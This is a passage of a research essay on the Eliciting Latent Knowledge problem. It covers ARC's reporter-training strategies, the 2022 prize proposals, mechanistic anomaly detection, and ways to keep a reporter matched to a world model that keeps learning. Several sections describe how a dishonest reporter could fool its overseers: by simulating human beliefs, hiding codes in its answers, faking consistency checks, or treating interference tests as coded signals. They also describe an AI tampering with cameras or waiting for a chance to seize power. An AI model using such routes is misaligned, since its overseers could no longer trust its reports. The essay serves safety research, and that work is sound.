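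The counterexample concerns how much computation gradient descent and science each need to reach the same knowledge. Gradient descent changes a network in whatever way improves its predictions, while people doing science make only changes they can follow. Either method might need less computation for a particular piece of knowledge. ARC compares a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a given protein folds as it does. The second might take far more computation to train. A solution to ELK is allowed to add only a little computation, so it could reach that limit before people have understood everything the predictor uses. A bad reporter can simulate people who know as much as science could teach them within that limit, and it will miss any tampering that depends on knowledge they lack.

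If a model never stops learning, the computation budget has to cover explanations of new facts indefinitely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that explaining a fact to people takes five times as much computation as the predictor needed to learn it, and that the owner can add only 10% to the predictor's computation. People will then learn 2% of what the predictor learns. After 1,000 new facts they will be missing 980, and after 10,000 they will be missing 9,800. The share they understand is still 2%, but the planner has ten times as many facts to exploit. To keep up on this budget, people would need explanations that take at most a tenth as much computation as the learning did.

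### Imitative generalization

People might instead take over what gradient descent has found. Imitative generalization, which Christiano and colleagues call speculative, searches for the change to human beliefs that would let people predict best. Nobody can try out millions of belief systems, so a model learns to forecast what a person with AI assistants would predict after adopting a proposed change c. A simple version of the score is

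S(c) = log P_H(c) + Σ log P_H(o | b, a, c).

The first term measures how plausible people find the change beforehand. The sum over the training examples measures how well people with the new beliefs would predict each outcome video o from the earlier footage b and the commands a. An operator then adopts the beliefs with the best score, runs the vault and labels the results.

Ideally, people learn how transistors behave and still mean the same thing by "diamond" and "robber". Ontology mismatch defeats the strategy because the beliefs that predict best may not include the concept of a diamond. Someone who adopted those beliefs could predict every pixel but could not say whether the diamond was in the room, so they could label only the observations themselves.

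The usual example of a mismatch between an AI's concepts and ours is an AI that thinks in atoms while people think in solid objects. An AI might also use more general concepts than we do, predicting long-term events from principles about how ideas spread without referring to what any individual believes. Christiano and colleagues don't expect the mismatch to be as tidy as in the atoms example. They worry most about one in which the AI's concepts are neither more detailed nor more general than ours, and people might not recognise them as concepts.

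ARC doesn't think this makes the problem hopeless. Suppose aliens handed us the code that simulates our universe, along with a program that turns it into video. Working out the rules in that code from scratch might have taken tens of thousands of years, but finding which parts of it correspond to people and diamonds might take only a few, because we could watch it run and the right match might be obvious once somebody had found it. But ARC wants to know how people would recognise the right match for any model they might be given, which is the problem it started with.

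Imitative generalization never reads the predictor's latent state, so recoding does not affect it, but more data can make it fail. The score counts the plausibility term only once, while every new video adds to the sum. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a set of beliefs built on familiar concepts starts 1,000 bits ahead on plausibility, and that an alien set predicts each video better by 0.01 bits. The familiar beliefs are still 500 bits ahead after 50,000 videos. The two sets tie at 100,000, and after that the alien beliefs score higher. Any steady advantage in prediction will eventually outweigh a fixed preference for concepts that people already have. The owner could forbid changes that delete "diamond", but the word might then remain with a different meaning.

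### Penalising complexity

Better data alone can't separate the reporters, so ARC tries adding a penalty to the reporter's loss:

total loss = L_R + λ · penalty,

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. If both reporters answer every training question correctly, training should favour the one with the lower penalty.

The obvious strategy is to penalize the reporter's complexity. This looks most promising if the owner trains a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamonds are. A translator for that question needs to define only a few concepts, while a simulator still needs most of the human model, because what people conclude about a diamond can depend on almost anything they see. One trustworthy narrow reporter would be valuable because the owner could require a general reporter to agree with it.

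ARC's counterexample makes the predictor bigger. If the predictor models the world as rigid bodies, a person is easy to define in its terms. This becomes harder if it models molecules, then atoms, then fields, because each layer can lengthen the translator. The simulator's length stays the same because it depends only on the human model. Christiano and colleagues concede that their physical example isn't realistic, and that the progression can't continue forever because the world is only finitely complex.

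A world model could run into this counterexample as it grows. Suppose the translator's length is k × N, where N is the size of the model, and the simulator has a fixed length H. The translator is shorter only while N is less than H/k. With invented values of H = 1,000,000 and k = 0.001, the penalty favours the honest translator until the model reaches a size of one billion, and favours the simulator after that.

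Many kinds of growth in the world model would not change the dictionary. Learning Portuguese, or learning that parked vans often precede thefts, adds nothing to the definition of a diamond. The dictionary gets longer when the model puts new layers between its own variables and the human concepts in the question. But the simulator may also get shorter as the model learns more about people, because the simulator can reuse that knowledge. ARC considered ways to prevent this reuse but decided not to concentrate on them, because a reporter that couldn't reuse the model's knowledge of people could still learn its own model of them.

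### Penalising computation time

A human simulator has to work out what a person would conclude from the whole video to answer even one question, whereas a translator may only have to look something up. ARC therefore considers penalising slow reporters.

In a predictor with 10¹³ variables, looking up an answer could also be slow, because the answer to almost any question might depend on a great many of them. But Christiano and colleagues say this counterexample leaves much more hope than their earlier ones. The predictor has already worked out what happened, so the translator can reuse that work, while the simulator has to start again from the video. This advantage could increase as the predictor gets larger.

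Training can still produce the simulator if the questions require little inference. Harder questions help only if the predictor has already solved them, people can label them, and answering them from the footage alone would take a very long time. A question about the contents of an encrypted message wouldn't help, for example, because neither reporter could answer it without the key. ARC can't rule out that someone could build a dataset of suitable questions.

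With continued learning, the outcome depends on whether that dataset changes. If the questions stay the same, the simulator's time stays constant while the translator must read more and more variables, so the penalty eventually favours imitation. If operators keep adding puzzles that the improved model has only just become able to solve, the simulator's time also rises. This is therefore the penalty most likely to benefit from a bigger model, but only while people can keep writing and labelling harder puzzles.

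### Penalising variables that the predictor computes late

The predictor computes the predicted video last. An honest reporter doesn't need the video, because the predictor must have represented the theft before predicting what the camera would show. So ARC considers penalizing the reporter for all the computation needed to produce the variables it reads, as well as for its own computation. In the pseudocode, the reporter receives the earlier footage, the commands and the random numbers that the predictor used to draw its latent state, and must recompute anything else it uses.

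In the earlier example, the burglar's fake screen rips some time after the theft. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has represented the theft, but the simulator can't answer until the predictor has also represented whether the screen will rip in view of the camera.

The breaker replies with a more careful burglar, who first takes over the camera so that it will show the diamond whatever happens, then steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the predictor represents the takeover at step 20 of its computation, the theft at step 40 and the final frame at step 100. At step 20, it is still undecided whether the diamond will disappear, but already certain that people will think it is safe. A bad reporter can stop as soon as it can show either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe so. It needs only 20 steps, while the translator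 needs 40 and the original simulator needs 100.

These numbers will change as the world model learns. If it gets better at predicting people, it may work out at step 10 what they will believe, and it might also learn to recognise thefts sooner. Training on video gives no reason to expect either computation to keep finishing first, so a penalty that favours the translator now might later favour the bad reporter.

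### Penalising inconsistent answers

A simulator's answers may each look reasonable but together form an odd pattern. Christiano and colleagues work through a case in which the vault has a 1% chance of stopping a burglar. Some of its command sequences have a feature X, such as repeatedly reading one memory location, which corrupts the memory next to it and eventually the camera. When X is present, the predictor gives tampering a probability of 49%. People can see X but don't know what it does, so they put the probability at 1%.

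The predicted video will show a diamond about half the time. When it does, the simulator predicts how a person would explain it. The person considers tampering and a successful defence equally unlikely, and either alone would explain the image, so the simulator attributes about half of these cases to each.

| Reporter, when X is present | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if the two were independent |
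|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | Less than 1% | 6% |

The simulator's two explanations almost never occur together, which suggests that they are made up to fit the video. A penalty on this kind of correlation would favour the translator. It would also be difficult to evade, because the reporter has no information about which other cases the checkers will compare with the present one. Christiano and colleagues cite the complexity theory result that an examiner can verify far more by questioning two witnesses who can't confer than by questioning one.

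A bad reporter could still fake the statistics by starting from the simulator's answers and adjusting them wherever they would create a suspicious correlation. To do that, it has to know where human expectations are wrong. It could find out by running the full predictor many times, which would take a lot of computation, but a model only slightly better than the human one might work nearly as well. In ARC's example, the human model has size N, the intermediate model 2N and the predictor 10¹² × N, so the reporter could run the intermediate model many times and still use less computation than a translator. Christiano and colleagues think this argument is far from conclusive.

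A system that keeps learning would naturally produce such intermediate models. Last year's world model may contain more knowledge than people have and still be much smaller than this year's. A reporter that had retained enough of the older model could use it to identify people's mistakes. The owner also can't require the reporter to give the same answers for every version of the model, because an honest reporter should change its answer when the model learns that a supposed diamond was glass.

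### Getting some use from imperfect penalties

A penalty that fails to make honest reporting the best strategy may still force a bad reporter to contain a direct translator. For example, the reporter that stops early in the case of the careful burglar has to recognise real safety as well as apparent safety. Christiano and colleagues suggest using imitative generalization to separate the translator from the rest of such a reporter. It would search for information that helps people, working with AI, score as well as possible under the penalty. If the search found a translator and some separate tricks, people could keep the translator and discard the tricks. ARC thought it plausible, though less than 50% likely, that better penalties would make bad reporters rely on translation in this way.

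If Christiano and colleagues were given a powerful AI at short notice, they would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering. They would trust a single report of tampering because, they argue, a faulty reporter is most likely simulating a person and would report that nothing was wrong.

This reasoning weakens when the world model changes, because an outdated reporter can give wrong answers of either kind. If each of 20 reporters independently raised a false alarm on 5% of harmless plans, 64% of those plans would draw at least one objection. The owner would soon be tempted to ignore the reporters.

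### The 2022 prize

In January 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to propose training strategies. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for one that could handle all the counterexamples published by then. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that ARC received 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded $70,000 for eight of them. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

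An entry won if ARC needed a new counterexample to refute it, and ARC found one for each of the main families of proposals. Most entries explored ideas ARC had already considered, and ARC was surprised by how often contestants converged on the same ones.

The most popular winning idea was to reward a reporter for being useful to another AI, which might, for instance, try to guess the predictor's internal activations from the reporter's answers. *ELK contest submission*, by Victoria Krakovna, Varma and Kumar, proposed a version in which the predictor itself has to rely on the reporter's answers. A human simulator would discard more of the world model's information than a direct translator would, so the predictions should be worse.

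A reporter could get around this by hiding information in its answers, most simply by varying the wording. Contestants anticipated that and restricted the possible answers, or required them to be consistent with one another. ARC replied that a reporter could still make up details that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, and use them as a code. Continued learning should increase the incentive to use a code, because a code isn't limited to what human concepts can express, and the part of the model's knowledge that they can't express grows as the model learns.

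Sam Marks proposed requiring the reporter's answers to change smoothly. Suppose a burglar puts up a screen in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of video. A translator describes the ninth and tenth attempts in nearly the same way, whereas a simulator reports nine thefts and then says that the diamond is safe. However, it is hard to define a small change in the world. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, adding "not" barely alters the latent state but reverses the meaning, so a translator's answers would have to jump as well. Even if the latent state is smooth when the reporter's training starts, the predictor might later learn a sentence-like code.

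Other contestants restricted what the reporter could read, by penalising it for using many activations, hiding some at random, or compressing the latent state first. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that keeps a list of claims in its own language. A fact's position in the list depends on what the predictor detected first, so no small fixed set of activations is enough. If the reporter can vary which activations it reads, it may need fewer to predict what people will believe than to report the truth. A compressed state can also be a record of what a person would think, since such a record omits everything a person wouldn't understand. If a model kept adding to its list, any fixed choice of activations would be even less reliable.

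Abram Demski's proposal tests a reporter by interfering with the predictor. The program makes the smallest change to the latent state that turns the reporter's "yes" into a "no", lets the predictor recompute everything that follows, and asks further questions to check whether the other answers make sense if the diamond is gone. A bad reporter can pass this test by monitoring one particular spot in the latent state. As long as the spot looks normal, the reporter simulates a person. If someone has altered the spot, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded instruction to simulate a person who believes the diamond is missing. Continued learning might break this code, but it might equally break the translator, and people would be inclined to repair whichever one passed the test most easily.

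ARC also considered training on a series of increasingly careful judges and extrapolating to a perfect one, an idea similar to one that Harris and colleagues tested on language models in 2026. ARC's objection to the strategy was that the reporter might only learn to simulate a judge slightly better than any in the training data. If every label is tagged with the judge who produced it, the reporter may model how people generated the data, and behave unpredictably when asked about a judge who could never have taken part.

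### Reporters for a series of predictors

Only one family of winning proposals let the predictor change. These proposals, from Derek Shiller, Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas, and Oam Patel, were to train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors. The penalty applies to the difference between each reporter and the next, so the final reporter may be very complex as long as each step is small.

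The contestants used the series of models as a way to reach one finished predictor. A brain-like AGI would generate such a series anyway, starting with a model that knows almost nothing, so the proposal suits brain-like AGI better than the problem it was designed for.

The counterexample from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), in which a predictor develops a second, fundamentally different way of predicting, applies just as directly. A predictor that simulates some regions of the Game of Life cell by cell and others as moving objects may need to convert one description into the other. A possible solution is for the reporter to use that converter to extend its dictionary gradually. But ARC is concerned with cases in which a full translation is more complex than either way of predicting. The predictor might then improve more by refining the new method than by learning to convert, until the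 new method replaces the old one. How often real networks develop this way is an open question that researchers could study in existing models.

### Flagging predictions that arise for unusual reasons

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022) proposes a method that doesn't need a reporter. The method uses examples in which nobody tampered with anything to find the normal reason why the predicted video shows a diamond, then checks whether the same reason applies to a new plan. In the normal cases, the video shows a diamond because a diamond is there. If the video predicted for the new plan shows one because of a picture in front of the lens, that explanation should not apply.

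The talk *Heuristic Arguments* describes how this would work for a model M that does well on a set of examples D:

1. Search for a heuristic argument, a formal explanation of why M does well on D. It refers to certain features of M's activations, such as the product of three of them.
2. Take a new input on which M also does well.
3. Try to predict M's success on this input from those features alone.
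4. If they are enough, M is succeeding for the usual reason. If they aren't, flag the input.

The method requires much less than a reporter does, because nobody has to translate the model's concepts or even understand the explanation. A program only has to be able to check whether the explanation applies.

Researchers used the quirky language models, which answer correctly for Alice and make systematic mistakes for Bob, as a simple test. The task is to tell the two kinds of behaviour apart without labelled examples of Bob's, which EleutherAI's *mad research update* (2024) presents as an instance of the problem. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tried many combinations of internal features and scoring rules. Some detectors did very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. As *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* explains, the detectors learned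 what was normal from easy examples with correct labels. They measured how far a new case differed from those examples and didn't use formal explanations, so their mixed results are weak evidence about whether ARC's full method could work.

### Matolcsi's objections

Alignment Research Center's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends a series of 2025 posts by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher who doubts that the method will succeed. Matolcsi worries most that nobody knows what the algorithms ARC plans to create would look like. He also objects that harmless events can be unusual too. Suppose that no example in D involved nanobots, and a robber then sends a swarm of them to lift the diamond. The AI shoots them down with its own swarm, and the diamond drops back into place. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any definition of the diamond being there "for the usual reason"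 would accept this case and reject a covered lens. He even expects false alarms whenever a robber brings an unfamiliar kind of drill, though others at ARC thought that only something stranger would cause them.

Christiano answers that the link between the diamond and its image must have a normal explanation, but the diamond may stay in the vault for a completely new reason. This is the right distinction, but to apply it, a program has to find where the model's computation stops representing the diamond and starts representing its image, which is close to ontology identification again.

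ARC often works on an easier version, where a slow, trusted model T and a fast, untrusted model U solve the same tasks. An anomaly is any case where U's answer differs from the one T would give, and the detector has to catch it without running T. Matolcsi doubts that researchers can find matching parts in two systems this different. In the extreme case, U is a strong chess network and T is a program that searches every possible continuation. They often choose the same move, but it is hard to see which of U's activations would match which part of T's search.

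Another proposal relies on the fragility of tampering. If the AI protects the diamond honestly and someone deletes half of its actions, the cameras may all show an empty pedestal. If the AI has faked the footage from two cameras and someone deletes only one of the fakes, the cameras will contradict each other. So a plan is suspicious if some part of it, carried out alone, would lead to contradictory footage. Matolcsi likes the idea but lists several problems:

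- A plan with 100 actions has about 10³⁰ possible subsets, so a program would need some efficient way to search them.
- An AI that hires people to tamper with the cameras may need only one action. Deleting it removes all the tampering at once and leaves no contradiction.
- If a robber is trying to fake the footage and the AI is defending every camera, deleting half of its defences will produce contradictory footage, although the AI has done nothing wrong.

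The method was also supposed to catch an AI that behaves well only until it sees a chance to seize power. Matolcsi points out that such an AI may always act to gain power in the long run, in which case its betrayal would have the same explanation as its good behavior.

### Where the method stands

Since those posts, ARC has turned to the more basic problem of estimating a network's behaviour from its weights without relying on samples of that behaviour. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of network more efficiently than sampling, when averaged over random settings of the weights. Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure that the estimator needs advice about. ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of how to supply that advice.

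Mechanistic anomaly detection is now an optional part of the plan and is mostly on hold. According to the same account, nobody has turned the hope behind it into a precise mathematical conjecture, and the account's author can't explain how it would work. Some of the author's colleagues remain optimistic.

One part of ARC's new plan, which is to watch the training and record each piece of structure as it appears, suits a system that keeps learning. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a trained network could be that opaque, studying the finished weights would be hopeless, so ARC wants to follow the structure as it forms. For a brain-like AGI, this would mean watching for as long as the AGI was in use, and nobody has estimated the resources that would take. But the method would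 be designed to record every change in the model, which a frozen reporter cannot account for.

### What counts as usual after the model has changed?

An anomaly detector compares new cases with old ones, so a change in the model can look like a change in the world. If recoding moves the features in the explanation, the detector may flag everything. That is safer than a frozen reporter that confidently gives wrong answers, but the owner can't use a detector that flags every plan. The detector can also fail less visibly, as it would after the quarter turn in the earlier rotation example. If it had learned what was normal from the number for the diamond, it would then flag plans according to whether the hallway light was on.

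The owner could find a new explanation after each update by running the original clean examples through the new model. This should handle recoding, but it doesn't handle new knowledge, because a model that has learned to tell glass from diamond may predict the old footage using a different process from the one it uses for new cases. The owner would want to add recent examples but couldn't be sure they were clean. The original examples were clean because the AI was then too weak to tamper without anyone noticing.

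If some tampering gets into the new examples, it counts toward what the detector treats as normal. For example, if a detector flags any explanation that accounts for fewer than 1% of its reference cases, it will flag a method of tampering that appears in 0.5% of them. But if the owner misses enough of these cases for the share to reach 2%, and then updates the reference set, the detector will stop flagging that method. Automatic updates can therefore teach a detector to accept tampering, though a detector that is never updated will raise more and more false alarms.

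The table compares the two tests. Of the verdicts on continued learning, only the one on a series of reporters comes from a published argument about a changing predictor. The rest are inferences, and those on complexity and time extend ARC's published arguments about large predictors.

| Strategy | Why it can fail with a fixed world model | What continued learning changes | Basis of the verdict on continued learning |
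|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from a human operator | The reporter simulates a more thorough observer | More plans rely on facts that no operator knows | Inferred |
| AI-assisted human understanding | Explaining knowledge can cost more than learning it | People fall further behind unless explanations are very cheap | Inferred |
| Imitative generalization | The best beliefs may lack familiar concepts | More data outweigh the preference for familiar concepts | Inferred |
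| Penalty on complexity | A large predictor needs a long dictionary | Favours imitation if new layers of concepts keep appearing | Inferred from ARC's argument about size |
| Penalty on computation time | The training questions may need little inference | Could favour either reporter, depending on whether the questions get harder | Inferred from ARC's argument about size |
| Penalty on late variables | What people will believe may be settled before the truth is | Could favour either reporter, and may switch | Inferred |
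| Penalty on inconsistent answers | The reporter fakes consistency with an intermediate model | Old versions of the world model can serve as intermediate models | Inferred |
| Penalty on working with many predictors | The reporter memorises the predictor | Updates break honest reporters too | Inferred |
| Usefulness to another AI | The reporter hides a code in its answers | The code becomes more useful as the model outgrows human concepts | Inferred |
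| Smoothly changing answers | Small changes in the latent state can reverse its meaning | A smooth latent state may not stay smooth | Inferred |
| Limits on what the reporter reads | Facts have no fixed location, and human beliefs may take less reading | Locations become less predictable | Inferred |
| Interference with the predictor | The reporter treats the interference as a coded instruction | Could break the code or the translator | Inferred |
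| A series of reporters | The final predictor may use a second way of predicting | The reporter may translate old knowledge and simulate a person for the rest | Published |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection | Harmless novelty can look like tampering | Causes false alarms, or lets tampering become normal | Inferred |

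## Ways to keep the reporter in step with the world model

Byrnes sees two ways to continue after programmers have trained a brain-like AGI's Thought Assessors on labelled videos. They could freeze the assessors by setting their error signals to zero and then deploy the AGI, though he isn't sure that freezing would work. Or they could show the AGI the videos again from time to time, so that the assessors keep up as its world model grows.

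### Freezing and refreshing

Freezing the assessors requires no further work after the first round of training, and it prevents the AGI's later experience from training them to overlook a problem. But the world model keeps learning. Byrnes imagines an AGI motivated entirely by a frozen assessor for human flourishing. As the AGI's concepts drift, the assessor might start responding to something random, which the AGI would pursue instead. An assessor used only to inform people would do less damage, because it would give them wrong answers without giving the AGI bad motives.

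Refreshing the reporter mainly takes up the AGI's time, because people can reuse the old labels. They replay the same videos through the new world model and retrain the assessors on the resulting activity. In the earlier rotation example, the reporter began to fail when the latent state had turned by 45°. If the state turned by 3° a day, the owner would have to refresh the reporter at least every 15 days. Nobody knows how fast a real brain-like AGI would drift. The old labels also don't cover concepts that people hadn't thought to ask about, such as glass copies of diamonds, so people would have to add some new ones.

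*New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* gives a reason to think that refreshing could never stop. Programmers can choose an AGI's "childhood environment", but it will eventually work in the real world and keep learning there. Byrnes compares this to children who behave as their parents want until they move to a distant city and find that other habits and beliefs suit them better. As a starting point, he suggests assuming that the childhood environment hardly matters in the long run. He is writing about motives, but the same should be true of many concepts. After years of work, an AGI would think largely in concepts it had learned on the job, and the original videos might contain little information about them.

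The owner will want to check that each refresh worked. Twenty yes-or-no questions with known answers are enough to rule out a scrambled reporter, which would get them all right by luck about once in a million attempts. But they can't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator, because both answer every easy question correctly. An owner who thought the translator three times as likely as the simulator should still think so however many of these questions the reporter answers correctly. Only questions on which the two would disagree can change those odds, and the owner can't check the answers to those except where a trusted operator has staged a theft. Without staged thefts, a refresh could therefore turn a translator into a simulator and still pass the owner's tests.

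### Realigning without labels

Engineers who maintain brain–computer interfaces have a similar problem. In the usual recalibration, the user tries to move a cursor to a series of targets. The engineers assume that the user means to go straight to each one, and refit the decoder accordingly. This works because the targets show what the user intends and so can act as labels, but it takes up the user's time and may need repeating every day.

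Other methods need no labels. A large group of neurons tends to vary in a few coordinated patterns, which are often more stable than the activity of any one neuron. A program finds these patterns in the old and new recordings, then rotates the new set to fit the old one as closely as possible. The old decoder can then read the realigned activity. Some versions use neurons that seem unchanged as reference points, while others match only the overall shape of the data.

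Matching the overall shape can fail in the diamond example. The diamond is present or gone and the hallway light is on or off, so the latent state has four possible values, which form the corners of a square. If all four are equally common, the square looks the same after every quarter turn, so four rotations fit the old data equally well. One restores the reporter, one reverses all its answers, and two make it report on the hallway light. If the diamond is present 95% of the time, two corners are much more common than the others, and only the correct rotation fits.

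Unequal frequencies don't help with the confusion that matters most for ELK, which is between whether the diamond is there and whether the owner believes it is. If the footage includes no hidden thefts, these two variables agree in every clip, so swapping them leaves the shape of the data unchanged. The program could then turn an honest reporter into one that reports the owner's beliefs.

The owner of an AI has an advantage over engineers who work with brains, which is that software can be copied. The owner can keep the old world model and show both versions the same videos. If z_old(v) and z_new(v) are their latent states for video v, a program can look for the conversion M that minimises

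Σ ‖z_old(v) − M(z_new(v))‖²,

summed over the videos. The old reporter then reads M(z_new(v)).

Nobody has to label these videos, so they can include hidden thefts that no person would notice. If the old model detected such a theft, its latent state recorded both that the diamond was gone and that the owner would think it was there. A conversion that fits the old states has to keep these two facts separate. In principle, this method could therefore preserve honest answers to questions that people can't check, which fresh labels on easy cases can't do. Nobody has tested it on ELK, and it needs an honest reporter to start with.

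The conversion also preserves only what the old model could represent. If the new model has learned to tell glass from diamond, the conversion discards that distinction, and the reporter would still call the glass copy a diamond. A brain-like AGI poses a further difficulty because its latent state is its current thought, and two versions that watch the same video may be thinking about different things.

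### Training the reporter and the world model together

The owner could avoid separate repairs by training both parts all the time on a combined loss,

L = L_W + μ · L_R,

where L_W measures the world model's errors in predicting observations, L_R measures the reporter's errors on labelled questions, and μ sets how much the questions count. Rotating the latent state leaves L_W unchanged, but it raises L_R if the reporter starts to answer badly. Training would then push back against the rotation or adjust the reporter at once. The owner pays for this with a constant supply of labelled questions, and perhaps with slightly worse predictions.

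ARC's basic design already partly ties the reporter to the world model, since the reporter is a second output of the network that makes the predictions. But Christiano and colleagues warn that shared parameters may favour imitating humans. They think a reporter trained jointly with the predictor would almost inevitably reuse the predictor's model of human behaviour.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model of human reasoning takes 5 million parameters and a dictionary from the world model's concepts to human ones takes 500,000. If the reporter has to learn everything itself, the translator is ten times smaller than the simulator. But if the world model already contains the model of human reasoning, the simulator may need only 50,000 parameters to connect to it. The simulator is then ten times smaller than the translator, although neither reporter's answers have changed.

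Christiano and colleagues discuss how to train a reporter from fewer examples, but warn against letting it learn quickly by borrowing from the predictor. They expect an honest reporter to need a lot of data, because ELK is hardest when the translation is complex compared with the predictor. If a jointly trained reporter learns surprisingly fast, that may therefore be a bad sign.

They also consider whether overlap between the reporter and the predictor could favor the translator. One of their penalties is smaller for a reporter whose parameters also help to describe the predictor, and the predictor has to model people along with everything else. But a human simulator helps to describe the predictor's model of people just as well as a translator does, and is simpler. They expect attempts to exploit the overlap to amount to "treading water".

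As a compromise, the owner could train both parts at the same time but give the reporter separate parameters and keep its errors from changing the world model. This would resemble Byrnes's design, in which the world model learns mainly by predicting sensory input while the assessors learn to read it. The labels could no longer reshape the world model around human opinion, but the world model could again drift, and the reporter could still use whatever information about people the latent state contains. This is effectively the same as refreshing the reporter at very short intervals, and the owner still couldn't tell from easy questions what kind of reporter it has become.

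### Pausing the agent to look inside

People could instead pause the AGI at intervals, study what has changed in its world model, and correct the reporter by hand before restarting it. If they could do this well, it would repair more than any other method, because they would find new and replaced concepts as well as old ones that had moved. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes gives four objections to relying on interpretability to make brain-like AGI safe: the world model has millions of entries, some of them may defy explanation, the entries keep changing, and a company that keeps pausing its AGI may lose to a more careless one.

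The objections about scale and change depend on numbers that nobody has. Suppose a world model has ten million entries and each takes an hour to understand. Reading them all once would take 5,000 person-years. If 0.1% of the entries changed each week after that, 250 full-time inspectors could keep up, which a large company could afford. If 10% changed each week, keeping up would take 25,000 inspectors.

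Inspectors have even less work to do if the questions are narrow. To correct a reporter that answers questions about the diamond, they need to understand only the entries that are relevant to diamonds, cameras and the ways of tampering with them. But they can't always tell which entries those are without understanding them, especially when the tampering depends on something people don't know about.

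Inspectors could avoid the pause by studying a snapshot of the AGI while the original kept working, so the company would lose no time to its competitors. But if the study took two weeks, the corrected reporter would fit a world model that was two weeks out of date.

Byrnes supports interpretability research and would use it as one part of a plan, but he objects to treating it as a reason not to worry about the rest.

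### Fixing the concepts in advance

All these repairs are meant to keep the reporter matched to a world model that changes freely. In a discussion of Byrnes's series, one participant wanted to force the AI to use a specified ontology, such as objects in three-dimensional space, and called this an "ontological lock". Programmers could then read the world model with ordinary code instead of training a reporter on examples, so they wouldn't have to worry about how a trained reporter would behave in unfamiliar cases. To measure the efficiency of a solar panel, for instance, a program could find the panel in the world model and query how much power it would produce under standard sunlight and atmospheric conditions.

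The lock limits what the AI can understand, but Byrnes expects a capable AGI to keep adding concepts. The participant who proposed the lock conceded that a locked AI probably wouldn't count an uploaded mind as a person unless someone programmed it to.

The lock reduces capability more if every prediction has to go through the required concepts. Suppose the SmartVault's world model is allowed to describe only solid objects. It can represent a burglar, a diamond and a screen in front of the lens, but not the transistor property that corrupts the camera in ARC's counterexample. It will predict badly whenever that property matters, so the SmartVault will protect the diamond less well. If the programmers allow extra variables for such things, the model's predictions will improve, but it may represent the corruption only in those variables, which the owner can't read without a reporter.

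### De Blanc's map between ontologies

An agent could translate its old concepts into its new world model instead of preventing the change. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is the first write-up of ontology identification that ARC knows of. It starts from the premise that an agent with a fixed ontology isn't very powerful. Suppose an agent has learned classical physics, and its goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by how atoms move. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, which would leave its goal without a clear meaning.

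A goal defined by what the agent observes would survive the change, because the agent's sensors stay the same. But de Blanc rejects this solution because people care about the world itself, and an agent may manipulate the signal that represents it. The SmartVault has the same flaw when it scores plans by their predicted video.

The method in de Blanc applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another matrix, A, gives the probability of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. A program looks for a map φ that turns each new state into probabilities over old states, and a second map φ⁻¹ that goes the other way (it need not be an exact inverse). It chooses the pair that minimises

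Σ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹),

where the sums run over all actions and D adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between matching columns. The first term is small if the agent can translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there, translate back, and get nearly what the new model predicts. The second is small if the translated state leads to the same observations. The other two make the same demands in the opposite direction. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in the two observation terms, which would make the matrices the wrong size. The version here follows the paper's description in words.)

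In the paper's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best result from ten runs of a simple search matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and the square beside each end with the old square in that position. The new middle square matched each of the two old middle squares with a probability of about one half. The agent's goal therefore gives a value of 1 to the new right-hand end and 0 to every other square, as most people would expect.

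A reporter could use the same map. To answer a question about a new state, it would translate the state into the old model with φ and give the answer it used to give there. This needs no human labels. Questions about the ends of the corridor would keep their meaning, but a question about the exact middle would lose most of it, because an agent that starts in the middle square has only about a 28% chance of returning there when its state is translated to the old model and back. The search would also take far too long for a large world model, as de Blanc acknowledges, and the method doesn't cover continuous models or agents whose sensors change.

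Christiano and colleagues' more basic objection is that the map can translate tampering as normality. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old model has two states, and the camera shows a diamond 99% of the time in "safe" and 1% of the time in "stolen". The new model adds a state in which the diamond is gone but a picture of it covers the lens, so the camera still shows a diamond 99% of the time. Translating this state as "safe" adds nothing to the divergence between observations, while translating it as "stolen" adds about 6.5 bits. The method therefore chooses "safe", as a human simulator would.

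This objection is strongest if the old model belongs to a person. If the old model is last month's version of the AI's own world model, it may already have a separate state for a lens covered by a picture. That state may fit better than "safe" because the two behave differently when, for example, the picture slips. The map could then preserve what the AI already knew about tampering, but it would still go wrong on kinds of tampering that the AI has only just learned about. Small errors would also build up over many updates. If each map had an independent 99% chance of preserving a distinction, the distinction would have about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred maps.

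### When the new model must contain the old concept

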